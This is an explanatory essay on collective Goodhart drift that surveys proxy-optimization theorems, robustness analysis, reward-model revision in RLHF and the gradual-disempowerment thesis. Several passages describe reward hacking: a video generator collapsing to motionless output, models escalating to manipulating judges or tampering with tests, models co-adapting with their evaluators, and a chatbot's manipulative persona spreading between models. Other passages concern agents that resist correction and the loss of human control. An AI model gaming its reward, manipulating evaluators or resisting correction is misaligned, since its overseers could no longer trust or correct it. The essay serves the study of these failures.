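# Which conclusions survive when the simplifying assumptions in models of collective Goodhart drift are relaxed

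## What do these models show, and how can an assumption be tested?

Collective Goodhart drift occurs when many interacting actors each optimize an imperfect measure, and a whole society, or a population of organizations or AI systems, gradually moves away from what people want as a result. Researchers study it mostly with mathematical models and simulations, since nobody can rerun a society under different incentives. Some writers on AI risk think this drift could end in a gradual loss of control, in which people slowly lose the ability to steer institutions and AI systems without a sudden takeover. All the models rest on idealizations, which are assumptions the modeler knows to be false but makes to keep the model simple, such as that the measure never changes or that nobody steps in to correct anything. When a modeler drops such an assumption, some conclusions survive and others turn out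 to have depended on it.

### Goodhart's law

The goal is what people want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. People reward, select or train using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Education is hard to measure, so officials reward schools for test scores instead. Teachers then teach to the test, and the scores stop tracking what pupils have learned. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and argues that the same pressure arises wherever incentives or selection rest on an imperfect proxy, though the failure is often only partial.

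In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, Marilyn Strathern popularized it, and attempts to formalize it mathematically are recent. The familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

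That sentence covers several different mechanisms. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four, and the school example can illustrate each of them:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the top scorers also means choosing the lucky ones, who then disappoint.
- Extremal: hard optimization pushes the system outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. A school that drops every untested subject is unlike the schools from which officials learned that scores go with education.
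- Causal: the correlation is real, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Leaked answers lift scores and teach nobody anything.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the proxy on purpose, like a head teacher who tells weak pupils to stay home on test day.

Demski and Garrabrant expect, roughly, that regressional problems appear under light optimization, and that causal, extremal and adversarial problems follow as the pressure grows. A proxy that has worked well under light pressure may therefore still fail under heavy pressure.

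*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

### From one optimizer to many

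Most of this theory began with a single optimizer, but *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a small model of what changes when there are several. Each agent i can push a shared system by an amount αᵢ. The metric and the goal rise together up to a threshold a, beyond which further gains on the metric hurt the goal. None of the agents intends harm, and every αᵢ is smaller than a, so no agent could cause the failure alone, but the sum of the αᵢ is larger than a. For example, if the threshold is 10 and three agents can each push by 4, any two of them reach only 8, which is safe, but all three reach 12.

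Agents also affect one another in ways that this model leaves out. They compete, so an organization that ignores the proxy may lose its place to one that pursues it. They imitate whoever scores best, including any shortcuts. They also use their own or other agents' outputs as inputs. In an example Manheim takes from Cathy O'Neil, a system predicts more crime in minority neighborhoods, so the police patrol there more and find more crime, and their records go back into the system as training data.

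*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern of behavior that spread from one company's chatbot to other companies' models. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but nobody had planned for the pattern to spread.

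### Three kinds of model

An optimization theorem proves what must follow when an optimizer pursues a proxy with limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot working for a human who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J < L of them in the robot's objective. Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the designer rewards only ad revenue and engagement quality, optimizing that proxy raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, so utility is about 14.1.

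The general theorem gives a more pessimistic result. It applies when moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, endlessly optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Agent-based models simulate many individual actors who follow rules, and researchers observe the collective behavior that results. In a typical round, every actor gets a score on the proxy, low scorers drop out, and slightly altered copies of high scorers replace them. After many rounds, the researcher checks what has happened to the goal, which was never part of the score. Two examples are Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), in which laboratories compete on publications, and Oliver Braganza's 2022 model of proxy-based competition.

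The remaining kind is a system of equations for a few society-wide quantities, such as human skill or the influence of AI systems. Each equation sets how fast one quantity changes, given the others. The modeler runs the equations forward in time and notes when a quantity crosses a threshold. Two examples discussed later are Sahoo's model of human capacity and a model from the research group EleutherAI.

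### Gradual disempowerment and the five claims

These models bear on a much larger argument about AI. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They hold that institutions also serve people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and that this dependence is much of the reason, though it goes unnoticed. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent.

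If AI systems replace human labor and thinking, institutions no longer depend on people, and people become less able to steer them deliberately. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Damage in one domain spreads to others, because money can influence policy and policy can shape culture. People eventually become disempowered, meaning they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. None of this requires an AI system to scheme. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and distinguish a relative form, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

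Kulveit and colleagues argue almost entirely in words. Their one quantitative sketch is inspired by economic scenarios from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the sketch, wages rise and then collapse as the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero within a fixed time, so the date of full automation is an input. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will help people "get what we can measure" and Dan Hendrycks's argument that evolution favors selfish AI systems, but they cite none of the Goodhart theorems or simulations described above.

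The reasoning connects the two literatures. Optimization theorems bear on the claim that AI systems will pursue bad incentives harder. Agent-based models bear on the claim that those who resist competitive pressure lose out to those who give in. Systems of equations bear on whether lost influence is ever regained.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest, political conflict and organized resistance, which Jedlička thinks would redirect events or even reverse them. This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and push back. They answer that each remedy tends to move the burden elsewhere. For instance, if the state redistributes AI wealth, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Whether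 that answer holds depends on how strong the opposing forces are, which a verbal argument cannot settle.

The thesis and the models together contain five separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

1. Divergence: the proxy and the goal come apart as optimization continues.
2. Harm: the goal ends lower than it would have with less optimization.
3. Drift without intent: selection among actors is enough to produce the drift, and nobody need want it.
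4. Permanence: people do not regain control once they have lost it.
5. Timing: the system crosses particular thresholds at particular times.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law describes divergence without harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that endless optimization leads to harm in their model, but they don't establish when, and the model includes no selection among rivals. Kulveit and colleagues don't forecast timing themselves, but they quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 40 percent chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that ends in extinction.

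### Robustness analysis

A conclusion is robust if it persists when the modeler changes the model's numbers or its structure. The biologist Richard Levins described a way to test for this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He estimated that a faithful model of an evolving ecosystem might take 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each need a lifetime to measure. Simplification was therefore unavoidable, and no manageable model could maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify differently. He called a result that appears in all of them a robust theorem, because it does not depend on any one model's simplifications.

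Levins also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test. The standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. Biologists could derive from it that a high r leads to a smaller average population. A quite different model, with many predator and prey species and no K, gave the same result. But in these models a high r also speeds up the crash after a population overshoots, a property that nobody had intended when defining r. Add a term −px for outside predation, and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The two models had agreed, and the result still reversed.

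Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later generalized this worry, objecting that agreement among models may reflect only "something common among the frameworks" and not the world. If every model of drift leaves out human correction, they can all predict that control never returns and still be wrong.

In the best-known reply, *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, the philosophers of economics Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) sort assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the modeler wants to study. In a model of drift, the main one is that rewards follow an imperfect proxy. Galilean assumptions, such as the absence of correction, isolate the main mechanism by removing a factor that the modeler knows or presumes to matter. Tractability assumptions, such as a convenient formula for measurement error, serve only to make the mathematics solvable.

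Kuorikoski and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Weisberg for the procedure. The analyst looks for a result that several models share, finds their common structure, states the link between the two, and checks whether that link holds under different parameter values. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede to Orzack and Sober that a model as a whole is always false, but they hold that parts of it may be true. A modeler who trusts the substantial assumptions more than those made for mathematical convenience learns something by finding that the latter don't affect the result.

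This defends using robustness analysis to show that a mechanism can produce an effect, but not using it to predict what will happen. Kuorikoski and colleagues have the first use in mind, so they worry only about results that depend on tractability assumptions. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control is making a claim about the actual world, which has auditors, voters and regulators. For that claim, leaving out such factors through Galilean assumptions matters just as much as relying on tractability assumptions.

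Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that models are rarely independent in the way the robustness argument needs, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) clarified their account in reply, in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the required probabilistic independence is unattainable, and that even a repaired version of the argument fails in most cases, if not all. This doubt is serious for models of drift because the same few omissions recur across them. But it does not affect negative findings. If a conclusion disappears when a modeler removes one assumption, it depended on that assumption in that model, however many other models produce it.

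Not every false assumption needs this treatment. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, imagine a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be wrong about many things and still help settle that debate, but not if it assumes the Moon is motionless. Similarly, a model that leaves out correction may work well for studying divergence, but it can't help determine whether the divergence is permanent.

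The table sets out what several of the models hold fixed or leave out.

| Model | Measure | Actors | Surroundings and end state | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Fixed and incomplete | One robot that optimizes completely | Fixed resource limit; endless optimization | None in the main theorem; an extension lets the human revise the proxy |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Fixed, with an assumed error distribution | One unspecified optimizer | Limit of extreme optimization | None |
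| Manheim, group model | Reverses at one fixed threshold | Several, without coordination | No passage of time | None |
| *The natural selection of bad science* | Publication count | Laboratories that copy and do not plan | Fixed rules of competition | None in the basic version |
| Braganza's model | Fixed | Competing agents who choose their effort | Fixed rules of competition | None in the basic version |
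| Wage sketch in Kulveit and colleagues | No proxy | No individual actors | Full automation within a fixed time | None |

Most entries in the table are structural assumptions, which are choices about what variables, links and feedbacks a model contains. Parameters are the numbers inside that structure. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Let H stand for human control, starting at 1, and let it erode at a yearly rate k:

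dH/dt = −kH

H falls below one half after about 14 years when k = 0.05 and after about 7 years when k = 0.10. However many positive values of k a modeler tries, control shrinks toward zero and never recovers, because nothing in the equation can raise H.

Now add a term for people who notice the loss and rebuild some of what is missing:

dH/dt = −kH + r(1 − H)

H now settles at r/(r + k), which is two thirds when k = 0.05 and r = 0.10, so H never reaches one half. If r is smaller than k, H falls below one half but stays above zero. Decline was certain under the first equation and only its timing was in doubt, but under the second, whether people lose most of their control depends on r and k, which someone would have to measure.

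## Does the harm persist when measures are revised?

Schools, companies and governments change their measures fairly often, but the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes an incomplete proxy that never changes. In a later model in the same paper, the human can replace the proxy while the robot is running, and under certain conditions the robot does good instead of harm.

### Why omitted attributes fall

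In the model, the human wants more of each of L attributes, but resources are limited. A function C, which rises with every attribute, measures how much of the shared resource a state s uses, and s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves the world through possible states until it maximizes the proxy, which covers only J of the attributes.

Suppose the robot settles in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor. It could then raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resource on something the proxy measures, so it would not have settled there. If the robot settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its floor. This happens because taking resources from those attributes does not lower the proxy, and the robot need not be hostile to them.

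Reducing an attribute to its minimum is not necessarily disastrous, since the minimum may be high or the attribute unimportant. Unlimited harm also requires that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. More precisely, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

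The condition fails, for example, when two goods, a and b, share ten units, the goal is a + b, and either good can go negative. A state with a = 1,010 and b = −1,000 is then as good as an even split, so a robot that maximizes a never does harm.

Harm arises when trade-offs get worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained from slightly more of the attribute divided by the extra resource it uses. If sensitivity falls toward zero as an attribute grows, the condition for unlimited harm holds, given some technical assumptions about the shapes of U and C. This plausibly describes many things people want. For example, the tenth hour of test practice usually teaches a pupil less than the first.

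### A two-good example

Now suppose the goal is √a + √b, so each good has diminishing returns, and the proxy is √a alone. The ten units start evenly split between a and b, and the optimizer moves one unit at a time from b to a.

| Moves | a | b | Goal (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

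Fully optimizing the proxy reduces the goal by 29 percent. The loss stops there because b cannot fall below zero, so the example shows omitted attributes reaching their floors but does not illustrate the theorem about unlimited harm.

Suppose people switch the proxy between √a and √b after every move, starting with √a. The split alternates between 6/4 and 5/5, and the goal never drops below 4.45. If they wait four moves before the first switch, the goal has already fallen to 4.00. Better measurement can't explain the difference, because √b is no more complete a proxy than √a. The harm depends on how fast people revise the proxy relative to how fast the optimizer moves. If the optimizer moves four times as fast, people need to review the proxy four times as often.

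The loss from each move also grows. The first move loses about 0.02, the fourth 0.24 and the fifth 0.84, which is more than the first four together. An organization that reviews its measures promptly therefore loses very little. But the early losses are the hardest to see, because after one move the goal is down by only half a percent and the proxy looks like a success.

A review schedule that works for a single organization may be far too slow for an industry, because many optimizers together leave less time to revise the measures. If four organizations each move one unit between reviews, the split is 9 and 1 by the first review, although any one of them acting alone would have left the goal at 4.45. This extends Manheim's point about combined effects to the timing of reviews.

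Blind alternation also fails to correct an existing imbalance. If the split starts at 9 and 1, switching the proxy after every move keeps it close to 9 and 1 indefinitely. Frequent revision prevents further drift in this example, but repairing earlier drift requires knowing which good is in short supply.

### When revision works in the model

In the revised model, the human reviews the state of the world at regular intervals of length δ. At each review, the human can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first assume only that the robot raises the proxy. Under that assumption, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might raise a counted attribute slightly while destroying an omitted one so quickly that any fixed review interval is too long.

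Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing. It may still reduce an attribute that the proxy omits, but only when doing so allows a gain in the proxy. The human builds the proxy from the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. They prove that, close enough to the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases utility.

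The size of the safe region depends on the shapes of U and C. If the robot changes the world at a speed below ε, the world can move no further than εδ between reviews. As long as that movement stays inside the safe region, every period brings an improvement. The human can repeat the procedure until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. In the two-good example, a split of 9 for a and 1 for b gives sensitivities of 0.17 for a and 0.50 for b. The rule rewards b until the split is even, where the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer applies.

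With more attributes, this procedure guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. To reach the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to leave every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged, while the human keeps pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive. They concede that both efficiency and this restraint would be difficult to achieve in practice. They also require that the robot not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy. This is hard for societies to meet, because organizations that do well under a measure have a reason to defend it.

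The harm in the main theorem depends on the proxy staying fixed. But the remedy of revising the proxy also relies on demanding assumptions, including that a human knows exactly how much each attribute matters at each moment.

### Revising reward models during training

AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they train a model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model to score well on the reward model, which serves as the proxy. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those that people judged, and the scores become less reliable.

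Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new preferences and retrained the reward model over four rounds. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare the proxy with a known goal. After one round, a language model that had moved far from its starting point got gold scores below zero, but after four rounds the gold score stayed positive even at that distance. The gains flattened after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every design they tried.

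Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method restarted the language model from its original checkpoint in each round. When they continued training the latest version instead, revising the reward model didn't undo the damage, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This weakens the comparison with institutions, because a school system cannot return to a saved copy of itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no restart either, but it lets a damaged attribute rise as easily as it fell. Wolf and colleagues link the language model's failed recovery to a loss of variety in its answers, a loss that may not have a close parallel in organizations.

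*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides evidence that faster revision helps. The researchers updated both the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best method matched conventional training on 200,000. They also report that when developers revise periodically, shorter periods bring larger improvements.

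Besides speed, the best method relied on choosing which pairs of answers to have judged. It picked the pairs on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most, so new feedback went where the measure was least certain. Earlier methods that updated continuously had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. A simulated judge, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied both the feedback and the final grades, so the experiment can't reveal goals that the judge misses.

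In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) revised the reward model without gathering new judgments. They gave more weight to the old comparisons that were most like the language model's current answers. On a summarization task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time under standard training, 71.4 percent with two stages and 73.6 percent with three.

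Better measurement explains only part of this gain. Developers normally penalize a language model for moving away from its starting point, and Ackermann and colleagues moved that reference point forward at each stage. In a separate set of single runs, standard training won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full three-stage method raised it to 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require revising the measure.

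Ackermann and colleagues also found that less frequent retraining worked better, contrary to the DeepMind result. They suspect that each new reward model disrupts another part of the training system, which must then relearn its estimates. The two findings are compatible if each revision causes a fixed amount of disruption and helps mainly when it adds new information. DeepMind's frequent updates included new judgments, while Ackermann and colleagues reweighted existing comparisons.

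### Why frequent revision can still fail

Switching quickly enough is sufficient in the two-good example, but an experiment with video generation shows that it is not always sufficient. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a score for motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

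The reward model was then repeatedly refitted to the generator's newest videos, and the generator was trained to reach a fixed high score. Average quality on a standard benchmark was 81.38 before training and 82.01 at step 350, but it fell to 71.88 by step 450. The generator was producing almost motionless videos, which do well on tests of frame-to-frame consistency. A lower learning rate only postponed the collapse, with the average falling from 83.60 at step 300 to 73.42 at step 750.

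Two limits on the generator prevented this. The reward gave no further incentive once a generated video scored as high as a real video for the same prompt, and another term pulled the generated videos toward the real ones. With both in place, Su and colleagues report an average of 84.05 at step 600. Their appendix lists two runs with the same limits that average only about 81.0 and 81.4, roughly the level before training. The limits seem to have prevented the collapse, but it is less certain that quality improved.

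The result fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that revision works best alongside limits on side effects. The real videos also gave the system a standard that the generator could not change. Without such a standard, a measure can follow the optimizer closely and still drift with it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this co-adaptation in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and argue that a model and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

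### Noticing what the measure omits

Someone has to notice that an attribute is getting worse before they can add it to the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a method for this on several simulated tasks. In one task, a program sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its proxy omits the political damage lockdowns cause. The program keeps restrictions tight even when few people are infected.

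Their method trains a program on the current proxy, compares its behavior with that of a reference program, and collects judgments of which is better. It then corrects the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behavior the proxy had overvalued. Programs trained on the repaired proxies outperformed the reference program in all four main tasks, including the pandemic one, and the method usually needed fewer comparisons than competing methods. These results suggest that a few well-chosen judgments can fix a seriously incomplete measure.

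However, the simulated judge in these tests ranked behavior by the true goal, with some random error, so it took every relevant attribute into account, including the political cost that the proxy left out. Real officials often omit an attribute because they can't observe it well, as with community well-being in the content recommendation example. People do notice some harms that they can't measure, and complaints or resignations may prompt a revision. But these signals tend to arrive late, and in the two-good example a late revision leads to a much larger loss than an early one.

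In one task, a program gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the original proxy puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The repaired proxy worked at first, but performance eventually got worse again when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized it for longer than they had during the repair. The repaired proxies for the traffic and pandemic tasks kept working under the same test.

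### The proxy treadmill

John and colleagues call the recurring version of this problem the proxy treadmill. A regulator replaces a measure that people have learned to game, people learn to game the new one, and the regulator has to replace that one too. In AI training, Wang and colleagues expect gaming to become more sophisticated as models grow more capable. A model may first exploit surface features such as length or flattery, then fabricate plausible reasoning, and eventually manipulate the judge or tamper with the tests.

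The goal can stay near its maximum even on a treadmill, where the optimizer exploits every version of the measure and the revisions never end. This happens with the alternating proxy in the two-good example. The danger comes when each new measure stops working before people can design the next. Revision also takes resources, and if an institution stops providing them, the optimizer keeps optimizing whatever measure is in place.

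How long a measure lasts depends partly on who is gaming it. Suppose a company pays a salesperson 10 percent commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 20 percent on anything above that. Sales of $4 million, spread evenly over a year, earn her $400,000. If she persuades every customer to sign in the same quarter, she earns $700,000 for the same sales. The company can switch to a flat rate, but then she may dispute what counts as a sale or win over her colleagues' customers.

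The company hired the salesperson because she knows more about selling than her managers do, which gives her an advantage. She sees opportunities they miss and can plan several moves ahead while they are still responding to her last one, so an agent like her can stay ahead of each revision to the measure. The company could hire former salespeople to supervise her or give her a stake in its long-term success, and audits and penalties may deter some gaming. But a sufficiently skilled agent can find ways around any of these.

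The more sophisticated side need not always win. Managers can often recognize a bad result without being able to do the job, and a repair can be temporary if the next one arrives in time. The argument that the more sophisticated side wins is stronger for AI systems, because their speed and skill may keep growing while legislatures and regulators take months or years to revise a rule. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, ε rises and δ stays about the same, until the world leaves the safe region before the next review.

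People could shorten δ by having AI systems do the reviews. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge brings its own blind spots and biases into the reward, and that the model in training can learn to exploit them. These faster reviews would help only if people could still check the judge against something neither system controls.

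## How much depends on the errors assumed in the measures?

Revising a measure is urgent only if optimizing it hard does damage, and that depends on how the measure goes wrong. The simplest way to study this is to treat the proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

For a school, M is the test score, G is what the pupils have learned, and ξ is everything else that affected the score. Optimizing the proxy means choosing options with a high M, and the models are used to work out how high G is for those options.

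### Normal errors

Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. On average, half of a school's score m then comes from learning and half from luck, so the school's expected value is m/2. A school that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and a school that scores 2 has an expected value of 1. The measure overestimates top scorers on average, but higher scorers are still better on average, so selecting for high scores does no harm, however strong the selection.

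The proxy does get worse at ranking the schools that remain. If officials keep only the top fraction α, the correlation between score and goal within that group tends to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√ln(1/α).

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high cutoff m, the expected goal is then about

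m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They state this for a goal that varies more than the error, but it also gives m/2 when the two vary equally and c is zero. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if everything is normally distributed, harder selection can lower the goal only if the proxy was negatively correlated with it from the start, and nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy.

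### Rare but very large errors

Huge errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but merely rare under a power law, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only like a power of 1/x.

An invented example shows the effect of rare, large errors. Of 1,000 schools, half are good and worth 10, and half are bad and worth 0, so a random pick is worth 5 on average. Scores are exact for 99 percent of the schools. For the other 1 percent, which are equally likely to be good or bad, a data error adds at least 100 points. An official who accepts any score of 10 or more gets all 500 good schools and about 5 bad ones, with an average worth of 9.9. An official who accepts only scores of 100 or more gets about 10 schools, half of them bad, with an average worth of about 5, the same as a random pick.

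El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version for a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and an independent power-law error. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends at its average without selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach the same end point for any independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. They also prove that the expected goal rises without limit if the error has a very light tail and the goal has no upper bound.

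When errors are independent, extreme optimization loses the gains from moderate optimization, but it doesn't leave people worse off than if they had never used the measure. This harm is mild, but it is enough to support the harm claim, which compares the outcome with that of less optimization.

### When the worst options have the largest errors

Now suppose that the error depends on the goal because only bad schools tamper with their scores. All ten inflated scores then belong to bad schools, so the official who insists on 100 points gets ten schools worth nothing, which is worse than a random draw.

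El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of dependence can make the expected value of the goal fall toward minus infinity. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which the goal cannot go below zero and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. The expected goal falls toward zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. The expected goal therefore falls faster when the tail is lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse.

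They distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Under extreme selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Goal with a heavier tail than an independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum | Bounded goal, independent power-law error |
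| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Large errors concentrated on the worst options |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier called the effect strong whenever the correlation among top scorers turned negative, which included the independent power-law case. Under the 2025 definitions, that case is only weak because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

Tampering and trade-offs like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are both sources of dependence. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes. The factory does the damage by using smaller moulds, which yield more nails but useless ones, whereas random miscounting would do little damage.

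Suppose the goal in making nails is quantity plus quality, and the proxy is quantity alone. In the additive model, where the proxy equals the goal plus an error, the error is then minus the quality. Past the best mix of quantity and quality, making more nails lowers the goal and raises the error. Theorems that assume the error is independent of the goal therefore don't cover such trade-offs.

### How much optimization is too much?

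These theorems describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict. Societies mostly optimize many measures moderately, so it matters how strict selection must be before harm begins, and this varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot two cases in which the error has the same power-law tail and a standard deviation 1/256 of the goal's. If the goal is bounded, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options has turned negative by the time selection is narrowed to about the top 1 percent. If the goal also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, the correlation turns negative only when selection is narrowed to about one option in 4 million.

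For the bounded case, their rule of thumb is that selecting fewer than about the top half may be counterproductive if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few social measures come near that, so if their errors are this heavy-tailed, even ordinary selection is risky.

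Another simulation models a recommendation algorithm that changes its users' tastes. The measure underestimates how addictive the content is, but its correlation with the goal is still 0.8 across 100,000 randomly drawn settings. The best setting for the goal has a goal score of 56,539, while the setting that looks best on the measure has a goal score of 986. The errors appear heavy-tailed, although the simulation has no built-in power law.

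Experiments with simulated agents sometimes show the same early gain and later loss. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized proxies of varying quality in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimization increased.

Their explanation is geometric and doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. The achievable behaviors form a solid with flat faces, and the goal and the proxy are each a direction in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves the goal at first. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may make the goal worse. The nail factory is in the same position once it can no longer improve everything at once.

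Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop, given a limit on how far apart the two directions can be. Stopping then prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

Later work supports limited optimization in principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. But if people limit the agent's capabilities enough, a suitable proxy still improves on the status quo.

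In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on the tail theorems to call for a principled limit on optimization, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. They argue that training never fully achieves its objective, and that the objective never fully captures what developers want. In their view, nobody can know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They regard strong Goodhart as a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI.

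The paper's case for caution is reasonable, but the theorems do not establish that default. The paper adds no new result about tails, and not knowing a distribution is no evidence that it is a bad one. Its main reason for caution is that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about AI systems that the theorems do not prove. The further argument that this leads to loss of control separately assumes that capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction.

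Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the scores include the goal as well as the error. Both models are small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the goal.

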